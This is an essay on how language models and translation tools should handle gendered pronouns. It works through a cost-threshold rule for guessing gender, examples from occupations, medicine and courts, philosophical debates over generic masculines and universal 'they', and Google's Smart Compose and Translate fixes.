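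The embeddings came from over 630 billion words of web text, collected in 2017. The researchers compared 30 words for people, such as "person" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women. The average gap in scores was only 0.017, but this was a medium-sized effect (0.465 standard deviations).

The result held when the researchers used a different kind of embedding, used medical text, or removed masculine generics such as "he". It also held, with smaller effects, for 538 words that describe personality and 252 verbs for things people do. Words for women were closer to feminine stereotypes than to masculine ones, while words for men were about equally close to both.

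These figures show that replacing "man" with "person" doesn't produce a word with a perfectly gender-balanced history of use. They describe writing, so they can't show what a reader pictures on seeing "person".

A short explanation can make "they" more informative. In another experiment in Renström's review, some participants were told that a job candidate's pronoun was "they" or "ze" because the person was non-binary. These participants more often chose a photo of someone who did not look typically male or female. Without that explanation, "they" had led people towards candidates who did.

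### A rule for guessing

A simple rule combines the two kinds of cost. Let w be the cost of a wrong gendered pronoun, n the cost of a neutral one, and q the probability that the more likely gender is right. For now, assume that a correct guess costs nothing.

A guess is wrong with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × w. The neutral pronoun costs n every time. Guessing is cheaper when:

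(1 − q) × w < n

Dividing both sides by w and rearranging gives:

q > 1 − n/w

Suppose a wrong pronoun is ten times as bad as a neutral one, so that w = 10 and n = 1. The threshold is then 1 − 1/10, or 90%. These values are only illustrations. The rule depends only on the ratio of w to n, so applying it doesn't require knowing their absolute sizes.

| Cost of a wrong pronoun, compared with a neutral one | Guess only if the probability is above |
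|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 50% |
| 5 times as high | 80% |
| 10 times as high | 90% |
| 50 times as high | 98% |

Someone who thinks a wrong pronoun is only twice as bad as a neutral one should nearly always guess, since the more likely of two genders has a probability of at least 50%. Someone who thinks it is 50 times as bad should guess only on very strong evidence. A first name such as "Emma" might be enough, but the word "nurse" would not.

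A writer can also lower n by avoiding the pronoun. The Government of Canada's language guide *Gender-neutral writing* recommends making the noun plural, dropping the pronoun or addressing the reader as "you". If one of these methods reduces n from 1 to 0.2, the threshold rises from 90% to 98%. A chatbot can sometimes ask which pronoun to use, and participants in the interviews by Gaba and colleagues suggested that it should. Asking makes sense when a question would trouble the user less than either pronoun would.

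The value of q must come from evidence about people. The probability a model assigns to a pronoun is a poor substitute, because it reflects patterns in text. In the GKnow experiments, for example, Llama-3.1-8B gave "she" a low probability after stereotypically feminine terms, although most nurses and hairdressers are women.

A correct guess may also have a cost, such as when a person wants to keep their gender private. If a correct guess costs c and a wrong one costs w, the threshold becomes (w − n)/(w − c). With c = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, it rises from 90% to about 95%. If revealing the gender costs as much as using the neutral pronoun, guessing is never better than using the neutral pronoun.

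When the source states someone's gender and there is no reason to conceal it, q is effectively 1. The right gendered pronoun then costs nothing, while a neutral one still costs n and prevents no error. The cost n may even be higher than before, since the neutral word now removes information as well as sounding less natural. For a person who goes by "they", "they" is correct and any gendered pronoun costs w.

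### One hundred people in an occupation

Suppose software writes one sentence about each of 100 people in an occupation that is 87% women, like nursing in the United States. It has no other information about them. Assume for now that 87 of them go by "she" and 13 by "he". The penalty is again 10 for a wrong pronoun and 1 for a neutral one.

| What the software writes | Wrong pronouns | Women called "he" | Men called "she" | Total cost |
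|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "she" | 13 | 0% | 100% | 130 |
| "She" at random in 87% of cases | about 23 | 13% | 87% | about 226 |
| "She" or "he" by coin toss | 50 | 50% | 50% | 500 |
| Always "they" | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100 |

Always writing "she" makes the fewest errors of the three gendered methods, but all 13 affect men. Guessing in proportion matches the group's makeup, with about 87 uses of "she" and 13 of "he", but gives many people the wrong pronoun. It makes about 11 errors for each sex, which is 13% of the women and 87% of the men.

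Without a neutral option, software can give women and men the same error rate only by choosing between "he" and "she" with a coin toss. If it writes "she" with probability p, it gets a share p of the men wrong and a share 1 − p of the women, and these shares are equal only when p is one half. The coin toss therefore gets half of people wrong on average, while "they" treats both groups equally without any errors.

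"They" has the lowest total penalty in this example because 87% is below the 90% threshold, but the margin is small. If the penalty for a neutral pronoun were 1.5 instead of 1, always writing "they" would total 150, and always writing "she" would have a lower total.

Suppose that 85 of the people go by "she", 12 by "he" and 3 by "they". Always writing "she" produces 15 errors and a total penalty of 150. Always writing "they" has a penalty of 97, because it is correct for three people and adds 1 for each of the others. The coin toss no longer treats everyone alike, because it is wrong for about half of the people who go by "she" or "he" but for all three who go by "they". Any method that chooses only between "he" and "she" will get those three wrong.

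A low average penalty can hide a large penalty for a few people. If an occupation is 95% women and 5% men, and a wrong pronoun has a penalty of 10 and "they" a penalty of 1, then always writing "she" gives a total penalty of 50 per hundred people, and always writing "they" gives 100. The rule of minimizing the average therefore selects "she", but each of the five men then receives a penalty of 10 instead of 1.

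Repetition makes the difference larger. If software writes about the same people every week, it misgenders the same ones each time. It will call a man in this occupation "she" 52 times a year and never misgender his female colleagues. Adding up gains and losses also assumes that small gains to many people can make up for a larger loss to a few, which is disputed.

A developer could instead limit the expected cost to any one person, say to 2, and have the software mix "she" and "they" at random. If it writes "she" with probability p, the expected cost to a man is 10p + (1 − p), or 1 + 9p, which is within the limit only if p is at most one ninth. Using "she" that often lowers the total cost only from 100 to about 94. Always writing "they" would be simpler and would keep the wording consistent across texts.

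### What the rule recommends in different texts

A job advertisement describes someone whom the employer hasn't chosen yet, so there is no individual gender to guess. "The manager will plan his team's budget" can only narrow the description. "You will plan your team's budget" sounds natural and has almost no drawbacks, so a gendered pronoun is hard to justify even if nearly all current managers are men. But neutral wording may not make readers picture women in the job. In a study by Lindqvist and colleagues, participants tended to imagine a man when they read about "the applicant". An employer who wants more women to apply might also say so directly.

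In a biography, however, gendered pronouns are usually the better choice. The biographer knows the subject's gender and may use hundreds of pronouns, so using "they" for a woman who went by "she" would make many sentences slightly less precise without preventing a mistake. It could also make the story hard to follow. If a university refused to admit a scientist because she was a woman, "the university refused to admit them" leaves out the reason. The exceptions are people who went by "they" and people whose gender the evidence doesn't establish, such as an author known only as "A. Cole".

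In a medical note, "a 66-year-old man has trouble urinating" points a doctor towards the prostate, while "a 66-year-old patient" does not. But a transgender woman who goes by "she" may also have a prostate, and a transgender man who goes by "he" may need screening for cervical cancer. Pronouns don't reliably convey anatomy, so the note should use the patient's pronoun and state the relevant anatomy separately. If the record doesn't give the patient's gender, a model should not add one, because another doctor could later take the guess for a recorded fact.

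In a court summary, an ambiguous "they" can lead readers to blame the wrong person, as in "The manager told the employee that they had broken the rules". Repeating "the employee" is worth the stiffness here. Gender can also be the subject of the dispute. If a woman claims her employer paid men more for the same work, "an employee said they earned less than their colleagues" leaves out the basis of her case. But if the court is protecting a witness's identity, even a correct "she" may reveal too much.

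Some sentences are about gender, so neutralizing them changes their meaning. "She was the first woman to lead the firm" would become "They were the first person to lead the firm", which is false if men had led it before her. The neutral wording is then an error, and it can be as serious as a wrong guess. "They became head of the firm" would be true, but it would leave out the point of the original sentence.

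The same problem affects statistics. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 100 women and almost no men. If a rewriter changes "1 in 100 women" to "1 in 100 people", the stated risk for the whole population is roughly twice the correct figure, which is about 1 in 200. If someone later corrects the number but keeps "people", the risk for women appears to be half what it is.

### "Pregnant women" and "pregnant people"

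Health writers disagree about whether to write "pregnant women" or "pregnant people". Each side thinks the other's wording can keep patients from getting information they need.

People who prefer "pregnant people" point out that some transgender men and non-binary people become pregnant. If a clinic's leaflet offers a test to "all pregnant women", these readers may wonder whether they are included, or expect staff to treat them badly. Supporters also argue that other readers lose very little by the change, since a pregnant woman can tell from the word "pregnant" that the leaflet is about her.

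People who prefer "pregnant women" reply that almost everyone who becomes pregnant is a woman, and that the familiar phrase is the easiest to recognize. Familiarity matters most for readers who are still learning the language or know few medical terms. The objection is stronger for phrases such as "people with a cervix", because a woman who doesn't know what a cervix is may not realize she needs cervical screening. Some women also feel that such phrases reduce them to body parts. Others argue that neutral wording makes it harder to discuss how health services have neglected women, because a problem that affects "people" no longer sounds like unequal treatment.

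Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "woman". If the word means any adult of the female sex, "pregnant women" already includes a pregnant transgender man, although he may dislike being called that. If it means someone who identifies as a woman, the phrase leaves him out. So each side can use the word consistently and still accuse the other of inaccuracy.

Other parts of the dispute can be tested. Researchers could give patients different versions of the same leaflet, then measure whether they understood it, felt it was meant for them and made an appointment. They would need to report the results separately for transgender and non-binary patients, and for women who have difficulty reading, because an average over all patients would hide harm to either group. The experiment with employers' statements found neutral wording reassured a minority and did not affect the majority,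 but those readers were considering a workplace and did not have to work out whether they needed medical care.

A writer can sometimes avoid the choice by addressing the reader directly. "If you are pregnant, ask for this test" is short, clear and includes every patient. "Pregnant women and other pregnant people" keeps the familiar word and adds people it may leave out, but it becomes tiring when repeated. A chatbot talking with one patient can use whatever word the patient uses.

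A summary of a study should describe the people who took part. If the researchers recruited only women, changing "women" to "people" would make the results seem to cover patients whom nobody studied. If they also recruited transgender men, changing "people" to "women" would misdescribe some of the participants. A model that summarizes studies should therefore keep the original term, even if its developers prefer a different one for general health advice.

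## Arguments over what the default should be

The rule for guessing requires an estimate of how much harm a wrong pronoun does, but people disagree about which pronouns are wrong. Some grammarians consider a masculine plural neutral. Some philosophers object to "she" even for a woman who goes by "she", while others think the word indicates a person's sex. A developer who chooses a default for a language model takes a side in these disputes, even without meaning to.

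### The masculine as an unmarked form

Defenders of the Spanish masculine generic argue that it is masculine in form but not in meaning. They call it the unmarked gender, the one speakers use when the contrast between masculine and feminine doesn't matter. Álvarez de Miranda (2012), in *El género no marcado*, compares it to the present tense, which Spanish speakers can also use for the past, as in "Colón descubre América en 1492" ("Columbus discovers America in 1492"), and for the future, as in "mañana no hay clase" ("there is no class tomorrow"). He says he has not heard of any group objecting that this makes the future tense less visible.

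The Royal Spanish Academy adopted this position in March 2012, when all the members at a plenary meeting endorsed a report by the linguist Ignacio Bosque, *Sexismo lingüístico y visibilidad de la mujer*. Bosque grants that society discriminates against women, that people can use language in sexist ways and that women should be more visible. But he denies that a sentence is sexist just because its grammar leaves women unmentioned. He cites a lecture in which the scientist Margarita Salas called for women to have equal access to senior posts. She counted herself among "los científicos" ("scientists", in the masculine) and plainly did not mean to exclude herself.

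Bosque also argues that nobody could follow the opposite rule consistently. Under that rule, even "Juan y María viven juntos" ("Juan and María live together") would be sexist, because the adjective "juntos" is masculine. He says that officials who use "ciudadanos y ciudadanas" ("male and female citizens") in public speeches still talk in private about having dinner with "unos amigos" ("some friends", also masculine).

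Salas's lecture shows that the masculine can include women, but not that it brings them to mind as readily as men. In the experiment by Gygax and colleagues, French and German speakers tended to picture men after masculine plurals. A defender of the masculine can reply that readers often imagine a man after a neutral phrase such as "the applicant" too, so part of the bias must have another source. That would limit what new wording could achieve, but it wouldn't make the masculine neutral in its effects.

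Bosque does condemn some sentences, such as "Los directivos acudirán a la cena con sus mujeres" ("The managers will come to the dinner with their wives"). "Directivos" should include women, and the writer has forgotten them. The English translation has the same fault even though "managers" is a neutral noun, which weakens the argument critics might make that the masculine form makes women easy to forget.

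Janice Moulton's "The Myth of the Neutral 'Man'" (1981) tests whether the English word "man" can be neutral, without relying on what readers picture. Moulton and Adele Mercier, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Philosophy of Language* discusses, look at sentences in which a writer clearly intends a neutral meaning. If "men" is neutral in "All men are mortal", the old argument about Socrates should also work for a woman: all men are mortal, Sophia is a man, so Sophia is mortal. But "Sophia is a man" is false. Moulton concludes that "man" names one group and that speakers extend it to everyone, much as they call any paper tissue a Kleenex.

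The pronoun "he" fails similar tests. Byrne (2023), in *Pronoun Problems*, opposes most proposals for reforming pronouns but calls the neutral "he" a myth. One of his examples is "If either of your parents were alive he would be horrified", which should sound normal if "he" could refer to a mother.

Moulton's test counts against the English generic more than the Spanish generic plural. "Algunos de los médicos son mujeres" ("Some of the doctors are women") is an ordinary sentence, whereas nobody would describe a mixed group of doctors by saying "Some of the men are women".

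The Spanish defense is also weaker when a word refers to one particular person. Speakers who know that a doctor is a woman will often say "la doctora", so readers who see "el doctor" will expect a man. Bosque points out that some female doctors prefer the masculine title "médico", but a translation model can't rely on that preference. A model that follows the Academy's rule for doctors in general can still mislead readers about the gender of a particular doctor, such as the one who is going to call on Friday.

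### No gendered pronouns for anyone

Writers who abandon the masculine generic could still use "he" and "she" for people whose gender is known. Dembroff and Wodak (2018), in *He/She/They/Ze*, object to those uses too. Their moderate claim is that English speakers have a duty not to call genderqueer people "he" or "she". By "genderqueer" they mean anyone who does not identify exclusively as a man or exclusively as a woman. Their radical claim is that speakers have a duty not to use gendered pronouns for anyone.

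They defend the moderate claim with an analogy. In 2015 Mark Latham, a former leader of the Australian Labor Party, publicly called Catherine McGregor "he". McGregor is a transgender woman and a senior military officer. Dembroff and Wodak give four reasons why this wronged her:

- It expressed disrespect for her identity.
- It implied that others may keep her out of women's spaces and opportunities.
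- It made her conduct harder to understand, because people interpret behavior in light of norms for men or for women.
- It reinforced the way of thinking behind the other three problems.

They argue that enough of these reasons also apply to calling the rapper Angel Haze, who identifies as genderqueer, "he" or "she".

The radical claim rests on separate arguments about inclusion, privacy and essentialism. The inclusion argument starts with the pronouns genderqueer people would need if everyone else kept "he" and "she". A single extra pronoun would give men and women a specific word each and lump all other identities together. Dembroff and Wodak compare this to offering gay couples civil unions but not marriage. A separate pronoun for each identity would be fairer, but New York City alone recognized 31 gender identities when Dembroff and Wodak wrote. People find new pronouns very hard to learn,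 and they would often guess a stranger's pronoun wrong. Dropping "he" and "she" avoids both problems.

Byrne objects that existing neopronouns such as "ze" and "fae" don't seem to differ in meaning, so it is unclear how dozens of pronouns would express dozens of identities. The difficulty of learning neopronouns matters less for software. The best models of 2025 filled them in almost perfectly when the text specified which ones to use, though they did much worse in free writing. But a model has no better way than a stranger to find out which pronoun someone uses.

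The privacy argument applies more easily to ordinary messages. In one of Dembroff and Wodak's examples, John tells colleagues he is going to Hawaii with his partner, and one of them asks, "Oh, is she looking forward to the sun?" John must either reveal that he is gay or go along with a false assumption. Byrne replies that a neutral pronoun would not protect someone like John for long, because an invitation to a barn dance could put him in the same position. Byrne thinks changing attitudes to homosexuality is more realistic than changing pronouns. Dembroff and Wodak had partly anticipated this reply, arguing that pronouns create the problem far more often than other words do and that correcting an assumption is harder than denying a statement.

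An email assistant that drafts "I hope she enjoys the sun" would put John in this position, but it could avoid doing so by writing "I hope you both enjoy the sun". This argument supports neutral wording only when the writer is guessing the partner's gender, so it gives no reason to avoid "he" if John himself has called his partner "he".

Essentialism here means the belief that gender is an intrinsic part of people that explains their character and social roles. Dembroff and Wodak argue that "she" in "She won the Booker Prize twice" suggests that the winner's gender has something to do with winning. To show why this is objectionable, they imagine English with different pronouns for thin and fat people, "fee" and "fum". Most people would dislike having to mention someone's weight in every sentence, and Dembroff and Wodak ask why gender should be different.

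A critic can answer that obligatory words don't suggest relevance. The past tense in "won" places the prize in the past, but no listener concludes that the date matters. This answer doesn't rebut the example of "fee" and "fum", since a compulsory reminder of people's weight might encourage prejudice even if nobody thought weight was relevant. Whether gendered pronouns encourage prejudice in this way is a factual question. Dembroff and Wodak cite studies that link gendered grammar to children's ideas about gender, but they call the evidence inconclusive and mention Turkey as a possible counterexample.

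Their proposal covers only pronouns. They leave open what to do about words such as "mother" and "wife", and they want speakers to be able to say "woman" where gender matters. A program that followed this proposal could turn "She was the first woman to lead the firm" into "They were the first woman to lead the firm". The result is unusual but still true, unlike the version with "the first person".

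### The pronouns a person uses

A more familiar view is that writers should use the pronouns each person uses for themselves. According to Dembroff and Wodak, LGBTQ+ organizations such as GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign typically recommend using the pronoun that matches someone's gender identity. This means "she" for McGregor and "xe" for someone who goes by "xe".

In *Telling Gender*, Kukla and Lance (2023) argue that calling someone a man is more like calling him a friend than calling him tall. They imagine a village with no tradition of adoption, where a family takes in an orphaned baby. Years later, a villager tells the child that these are not her real parents, and she insists that they are. Both know all the facts about her birth, so they disagree about how other people should treat the family. Gendered words, they argue, similarly place people under expectations about clothes,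 work, sport and much else, so more is at stake than hurt feelings or factual errors. Kukla and Lance conclude that others should respect what people say about their own gender.

One objection is that a word can both state a fact and affect how people treat someone. In a sport with weight classes, an athlete's weight determines their opponents, but a statement about that weight is still true or false. Kukla and Lance accept this about weight, but reply that when speakers attribute a gender to someone, they are mainly setting expectations. Even if they are right about conversation, people read a summary to learn what the source said, so a wrong pronoun in a summary is a factual error and may also harm the person.

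Following a person's preferences can lead to a different pronoun than following Dembroff and Wodak, who hold that the duty does not depend on preferences. In an interview that Byrne quotes, Haze said that "him" and "her" were both fine and complained, "I sound like four people when I get written about as 'they'." Someone who follows preferences could therefore write "she". Dembroff and Wodak's position is harder to defend to Haze than to the public. It is also harder to apply in software, since people can simply state their preferences.

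The two views conflict most sharply over people who go by "he" or "she". In April 2019, Saguy and Williams, in *Why We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns*, proposed using "they" for everyone. Alex Hanna, Nikki Stevens, Os Keyes and Maliha Ahmed replied the next month in Scientific American's *Actually, We Should Not All Use They/Them Pronouns*. They argue that gender is an important part of many trans people's identity and that actively avoiding it is "another form of violence". Some trans women have fought for years for officials and others to recognize them as women, and a universal "they" would erase that recognition.

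Hanna and colleagues also doubt that the change would help much. Bangla has no gendered pronouns, but its speakers still ask whether a friend is a "bondhu" (male) or a "bandhobi" (female), and women still face discrimination.

Saguy and Williams then joined Dembroff and Wodak to write a response, *We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns ... Eventually* (2019). They agree that avoiding gender for only some people can be wrong. A gender-nonconforming passenger had told them about an airport officer who added "sir" or "ma'am" when thanking every other passenger but said only "Thank you" to this one. The passenger felt stigmatized. If the officer had said only "Thank you" to everyone, nobody would have stood out. Saguy and colleagues argue that a trans woman's preference for "she" is best understood as a wish to be treated like other women. Finnish speakers call all women "hän", so they do not wrong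 a trans woman by calling her "hän" too.

This response relies on Dembroff and Wodak's 2018 distinction between denying someone's gender and not affirming it. A student who writes "Professor Cole" doesn't affirm the professor's gender, and nobody objects. English also has no pronouns for religion or nationality, and people don't usually feel that this denies who they are.

But a trans woman may have good reason to object to being called "they" while other women are still called "she". The writer Julia Serano, whom Dembroff and Wodak quote, complains that people use neopronouns for trans people without their consent but never for anyone else. Dembroff and Wodak concede that "they" can currently imply that a trans woman is not really a woman, and that the duty they propose gives way in such cases. They advise people to start by using "they" for themselves and for others who don't face this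 risk.

Hernandez, in *Gender Affirmation and Loving Attention*, thinks this concession does not go far enough. Loving attention, an idea Hernandez takes from the philosopher Iris Murdoch, means trying to see people on their own terms, without letting one's own worries and wishes distort the view. Gender is often a large part of how trans people see themselves, because they have had to think hard about it and other people often refuse to accept it. Calling a trans woman "she" can express this attention. On this account, a duty merely not to deny her gender leaves out something valuable, even if everyone else is called "they" too.

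It is doubtful whether a program's "she" could have this value. Hernandez considers even a person's "she" fragile if the speaker privately thinks of the woman as a man, so the value depends on how one person sees another. The objection to selective use applies more directly to software because it concerns what readers can infer from a text.

A company could try to avoid selective use by making "they" its house style for everyone. Dembroff and Wodak recommend something similar to journals and publishers. If a journal calls every author "they", the word reveals nothing about an author who is trans. But a chatbot's sentences often end up in emails and documents next to sentences that people wrote. A reader who finds "she" for one colleague and "they" for another cannot tell that "they" is a house style.

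Saguy and Williams (2022) interviewed 54 progressive gender activists for *A Little Word That Means A Lot* and distinguished three uses of singular "they": as a non-binary person's pronoun, as a universal pronoun, and for someone whose gender the speaker doesn't know. The word alone doesn't show which use is meant. A trans woman who reads "they" about herself may suspect that it labels her non-binary, even if the software uses "they" for everyone.

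### Pronouns as words for sex

Byrne argues instead that "she" conveys that the referent is biologically female, whether a person or another animal. "She is in the field" is fine if the speaker means a mare, but needs correcting if the horse is a stallion. The speaker can't withdraw the information by adding "but that animal is not female". Even someone who says "It is false that she is in the field" presents the animal as female. Byrne concludes that the information about sex is part of the pronoun's meaning and not just a hint.

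Byrne does not conclude that writers should always choose the pronoun that matches a person's sex. He imagines Tom, a trans man who has had surgery, takes testosterone and lives as a man. Byrne calls "she" Tom's linguistically correct pronoun and "he" his courtesy pronoun. He says that using "she" at Tom's workplace would be cruel and would invade his privacy, but he denies that "she" wrongs Tom in every situation. He thinks "she" would convey something true and relevant if two close friends were privately discussing how testosterone might affect Tom's health.

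He answers Dembroff and Wodak's arguments in the same way. If "she" conveys to the friends only that Tom is female, then using it for Tom conveys nothing false. It also doesn't imply anything about which bathroom Tom may use. Boys, for example, may use a bathroom marked "Men" although they are not men.

Byrne also has doubts about "they" for non-binary people. He argues that if people who don't fit stereotypes are increasingly called "they", "he" and "she" will become more closely tied to those stereotypes. He adds that "Smith has recorded their new album" usually suggests that Smith has asked for "they". That implication is a problem for anyone who wants "they" as a neutral default for named people, even if they reject the rest of his argument.

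The way Tom's colleagues use "he" is a problem for Byrne's account of meaning. Byrne says they call Tom "he" because it would never occur to them to say anything else. Most don't know that Tom is trans and may be mistaken about his sex, but the few who do know say "he" just as naturally. This suggests that "he" can convey how a person lives. Byrne allows that pronouns may have changed in some contexts, but says his argument only requires them to convey sex in many ordinary ones. As evidence, he notes that people who oppose trans women competing in women's sports often call a trans athlete "he", and that their critics don't usually accuse them of misusing English.

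Kukla and Lance would object even if Byrne were right about the meaning. On their view, a true description can still put someone in a social position that that person has good reason to reject.

This dispute affects fewer machine-written texts than one might expect. When a model summarizes an email that calls Tom "he", it usually has no other information about his sex or gender, so both sides would have it write "he". The dispute matters when a text reveals that someone is trans and the person's sex is relevant, as in a medical record. Even then, a writer can keep "he" and state the medical facts explicitly.

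Quoted speech needs separate treatment. Byrne describes a 2018 trial in England in which an assault victim kept calling her attacker, a trans woman, "he", although the judge had told her to say "she" or "the defendant". Changing "he" to "she" in a summary of her testimony would misreport what she said, but using "he" as the summary's own wording would misgender the defendant. A model can avoid both errors by quoting the victim exactly and writing "the defendant" everywhere else.

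### Four policies for invented people

A surgeon in a new story has no sex, identity or preferences until someone invents them, so most of these arguments don't apply. Dembroff and Wodak suggest that the duty they propose may not apply when actors call Hamlet "he". The remaining question is what a large set of stories should look like.

Suppose a system writes 100 stories about surgeons in a country where 30% of surgeons are women. In older stories from that country, only 10% of surgeons are women.

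| Policy | Women | Men | Gender not stated | Standard that it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 0 | 0 | 100 | no story assumes a gender |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 0 | women and men appear equally often |
| Real-world proportions | 30 | 70 | 0 | the stories match the profession |
| Deliberate correction | 75 | 25 | 0 | old and new stories together move toward balance |

No system can meet all of these standards in this example. A story that makes the surgeon a woman or a man is not gender-neutral. Equal numbers of female and male surgeons match the profession only if half of all surgeons are women. Critics could therefore call the same 100 stories inaccurate or biased, depending on which standard they applied.

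**Neutral wording** adds nothing the user didn't ask for, and it suits a short text where the surgeon's gender doesn't matter. But readers may picture a man anyway. In a longer story, the surgeon may also need a name, a past and a family, and a writer who keeps avoiding gender will start to draw attention to it.

An advantage of **equal shares** is that fiction doesn't have to match today's workforce. But someone who learned about the world from such stories would conclude that half of all midwives are men. The policy also requires a decision about which groups should be equal. If non-binary people are a third group, they make up a third of all surgeons, far more than in real life, but with only two groups they never appear. Equal numbers also don't guarantee equal roles, since all 50 women could be assistants to male surgeons.

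**Real-world proportions** suit realistic or historical fiction, provided the writer chooses the right place and period. But they can mean that an individual reader almost never encounters small groups. If 2% of the people in an occupation are men, someone who reads 20 stories about it has a 67% chance of never reading about a man (0.98²⁰). If readers choose careers partly because of what they read, the stories may also help keep the proportions as they are.

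**Deliberate correction** accounts for old stories that stay in circulation. Suppose the older collection has 900 stories about surgeons, 90 of them about women. If 75% of the surgeons in new stories are women, the combined collection reaches an even balance after 1,440 new stories, because 90 + 1,080 is half of 2,340. If new stories were split equally between women and men, women would make up only about 35% of the combined collection at that point, and their share would never quite reach half.

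By the same calculation, the policy would have to end after 1,440 stories to avoid creating the opposite imbalance. Someone who reads only the new stories would see that imbalance from the start. A publisher that knows its own catalog can set a sensible target and end date, but a chatbot doesn't know what its users have already read.

More female characters overall would not necessarily weaken stereotypes either, as the models' stories about occupations showed. Weakening them would require more female carpenters and more male nurses.

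Equal shares of women and men work well in a schoolbook with 40 examples, because one child will read them all and can notice the balance. When a user asks for a single story about a surgeon, the policy only determines the odds of getting a woman or a man.

### Writing for millions

A novelist who makes a surgeon a man hasn't wronged anyone, and the next novelist may make one a woman. But if one system writes a million stories about surgeons and makes the surgeon a man in 95% of them, its users can't rely on a different author to even out the numbers. The developer can also count the results, whereas no single novelist sees the pattern across everyone's novels.

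Some of the philosophers' arguments support a special duty for systems that generate text. Kukla and Lance argue that a single gendered remark does little, and that holding people to gender norms takes constant repetition. A system that makes the same choice a million times contributes far more of that repetition than any one author. Dembroff and Wodak likewise expect changes by institutions to have more lasting effects than changes by individuals.

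Individual readers encounter the skew even though nobody reads a million stories. If 95% of the surgeons are men, someone who reads only five stories has a 77% chance of finding five male surgeons, and so does every other user. Many human authors with different habits would give readers a more varied selection.

Another objection is that a duty to balance the world's stories would give a few companies the power to decide how often women and men should appear in them, which people who already distrust those companies may not welcome. Yet a company can't avoid this influence, because its model has some default for characters' gender even if nobody chose it. The company can measure the default, publish the figures and make the default easy to change. The argument from scale supports these steps better than it supports any particular ratio, especially since the experiments on readers mostly measured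 the effects of a few sentences, not of years of reading.

Scale also affects how errors about real people add up. For example, two programs might each write once a week about the same 1,000 employees, 970 women and 30 men. The first always writes "she", so it misgenders the same 30 men every week. The second makes more mistakes, but spreads them among employees at random.

| | Errors per week | Errors per year | Errors per person per year |
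|---|---|---|---|
| Always "she" | 30 | 1,560 | 52 for each man, none for each woman |
| Random errors | 40 | 2,080 | about 2 for everyone |

Someone who cares only about the total number of errors will prefer the first program. An opponent can point out that it spares each woman only about two errors a year, while each man suffers 50 more. Each man's complaint about the first program is more serious than any woman's complaint about the second, and on this view adding up the women's smaller complaints doesn't change that.

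Even someone who accepts adding up harms may prefer the second program, because harm may not be proportional to the number of errors. Dembroff and Wodak say that repeated slights such as misgendering can lead to serious physical and psychological health problems. If the harm to a person grows with the square of the number of errors, the first program causes 81,120 units of harm (30 × 52²) and the second only about 6,300. If people instead mind each new error less than the last, the first program has an even greater advantage than it does when we just count errors. Because the answer depends on how harm accumulates, a lower error count is not enough to justify a program that makes all its errors about the same 30 people.

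The harm from a universal "they" can also fall mostly on a minority. Most women might barely notice losing "she" in a company newsletter, but the loss could matter a great deal to a trans woman who had struggled to get colleagues to use it. A default that keeps every stated pronoun and uses "they" only where none is known avoids most of this harm.

### Following the user's wording

Developers could try to stay out of these disputes by having the model copy the user's choice of words, such as "chairman" or "they". This policy has a good justification, since users are responsible for what they send and may resent a program that corrects their language.

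Many requests, such as "Write a story about a surgeon", don't indicate a preference about the person's gender. Similarly, when a model translates a Turkish pronoun that can mean "he", "she" or "they" into English, it has to pick one.

The text is also often about someone other than the user. Dembroff and Wodak describe Asher, a graduate student who identifies as a man but whom most people take for a woman. His new advisor, Maria, calls him "she". If Maria asks a chatbot for a letter of recommendation and writes "she" in her request, the letter will misgender Asher. The chatbot has no reason to write "he", and Asher may not want the letter to reveal that he is trans. "They" would protect him only if the chatbot used it for all of Maria's students, because otherwise the letter might reveal that there was something to hide.

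The conflict is more direct when the user knows the right pronoun and asks for another. A user might write, "Sam goes by 'they', but say 'he' in the reference letter." Following the instruction respects the user's control over the letter but misgenders Sam. If Sam is a character in a novel, having another character call Sam "he" may be essential to the plot, and no real person is misgendered. A sensible policy would treat the two requests differently, so the developer has to judge what each text is for.

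Matching the user's wording also tends to preserve existing habits. The French models wrote more masculine generics for users who used them, and the German instructions allow the gender star only after the user has typed one.

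## How companies, language authorities and governments set the default

A program that suggests words before the user types them can't follow the user's wording. Google faced this problem in January 2018 while testing Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that offers to finish sentences. When a research scientist at the company typed "I am meeting an investor next week", the software suggested "Do you want to meet him?" KPBS (2018) reported that the team tried several fixes, but none worked. Google then stopped the software from suggesting any gendered pronouns.

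### Leaving the pronoun to the user

When a user typed "I love" in Gmail, it might suggest "you" or "it", but not "him" or "her". Google thought the risk of guessing someone's gender wrongly and offending users was too high, according to *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*, a Reuters story in Global News. The public learned of the block in November 2018, but an article on the Washington University in St. Louis website notes that Google said the block had applied since the suggestion feature launched in May.

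The block also removed correct suggestions, such as "her" after "My sister called, and I told". But this was a small inconvenience, because users could type the word themselves, and hardly any guess is worth the risk when avoiding it takes only a few keystrokes. Smart Compose was helping with 11% of messages sent from Gmail.com, and Government Technology's *Question of the Day* (2018) reports that the block affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose made a suggestion.

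Google still offers Smart Compose, and according to its help page, *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, suggestions follow each user's writing style by default. It is unclear whether Smart Compose still blocks gendered pronouns. That method wouldn't work for a chatbot, which has to finish its own sentences.

### Two translations instead of one

Google Translate has to produce complete sentences, so Google chose a different solution for it. Until December 2018, the service gave one translation even when the original left a person's gender open. *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) announced that the service would show both a feminine and a masculine version for some words and sentences. PPC Land reported that a user who entered the Turkish "o bir doktor" would now get both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". English words such as "surgeon" also got two translations in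 French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

The first system needed a lot of data to train a program that recognized gender-neutral Turkish sentences. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes a replacement that works on the translation instead. It translates the sentence and checks whether the result has a gender that the original lacks. If so, a second program rewrites the translation in the other gender, and a final check confirms that nothing else changed. VentureBeat reported that Google used this method to add gender-specific translations from English into Spanish and from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English.

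Showing both versions lets the user see that the original did not specify a gender. A user who knows the doctor can pick the right version, but a user who doesn't still has to guess. Neither version suits a doctor who goes by "they". In 2018 Google said only that it was thinking about how to handle non-binary gender.

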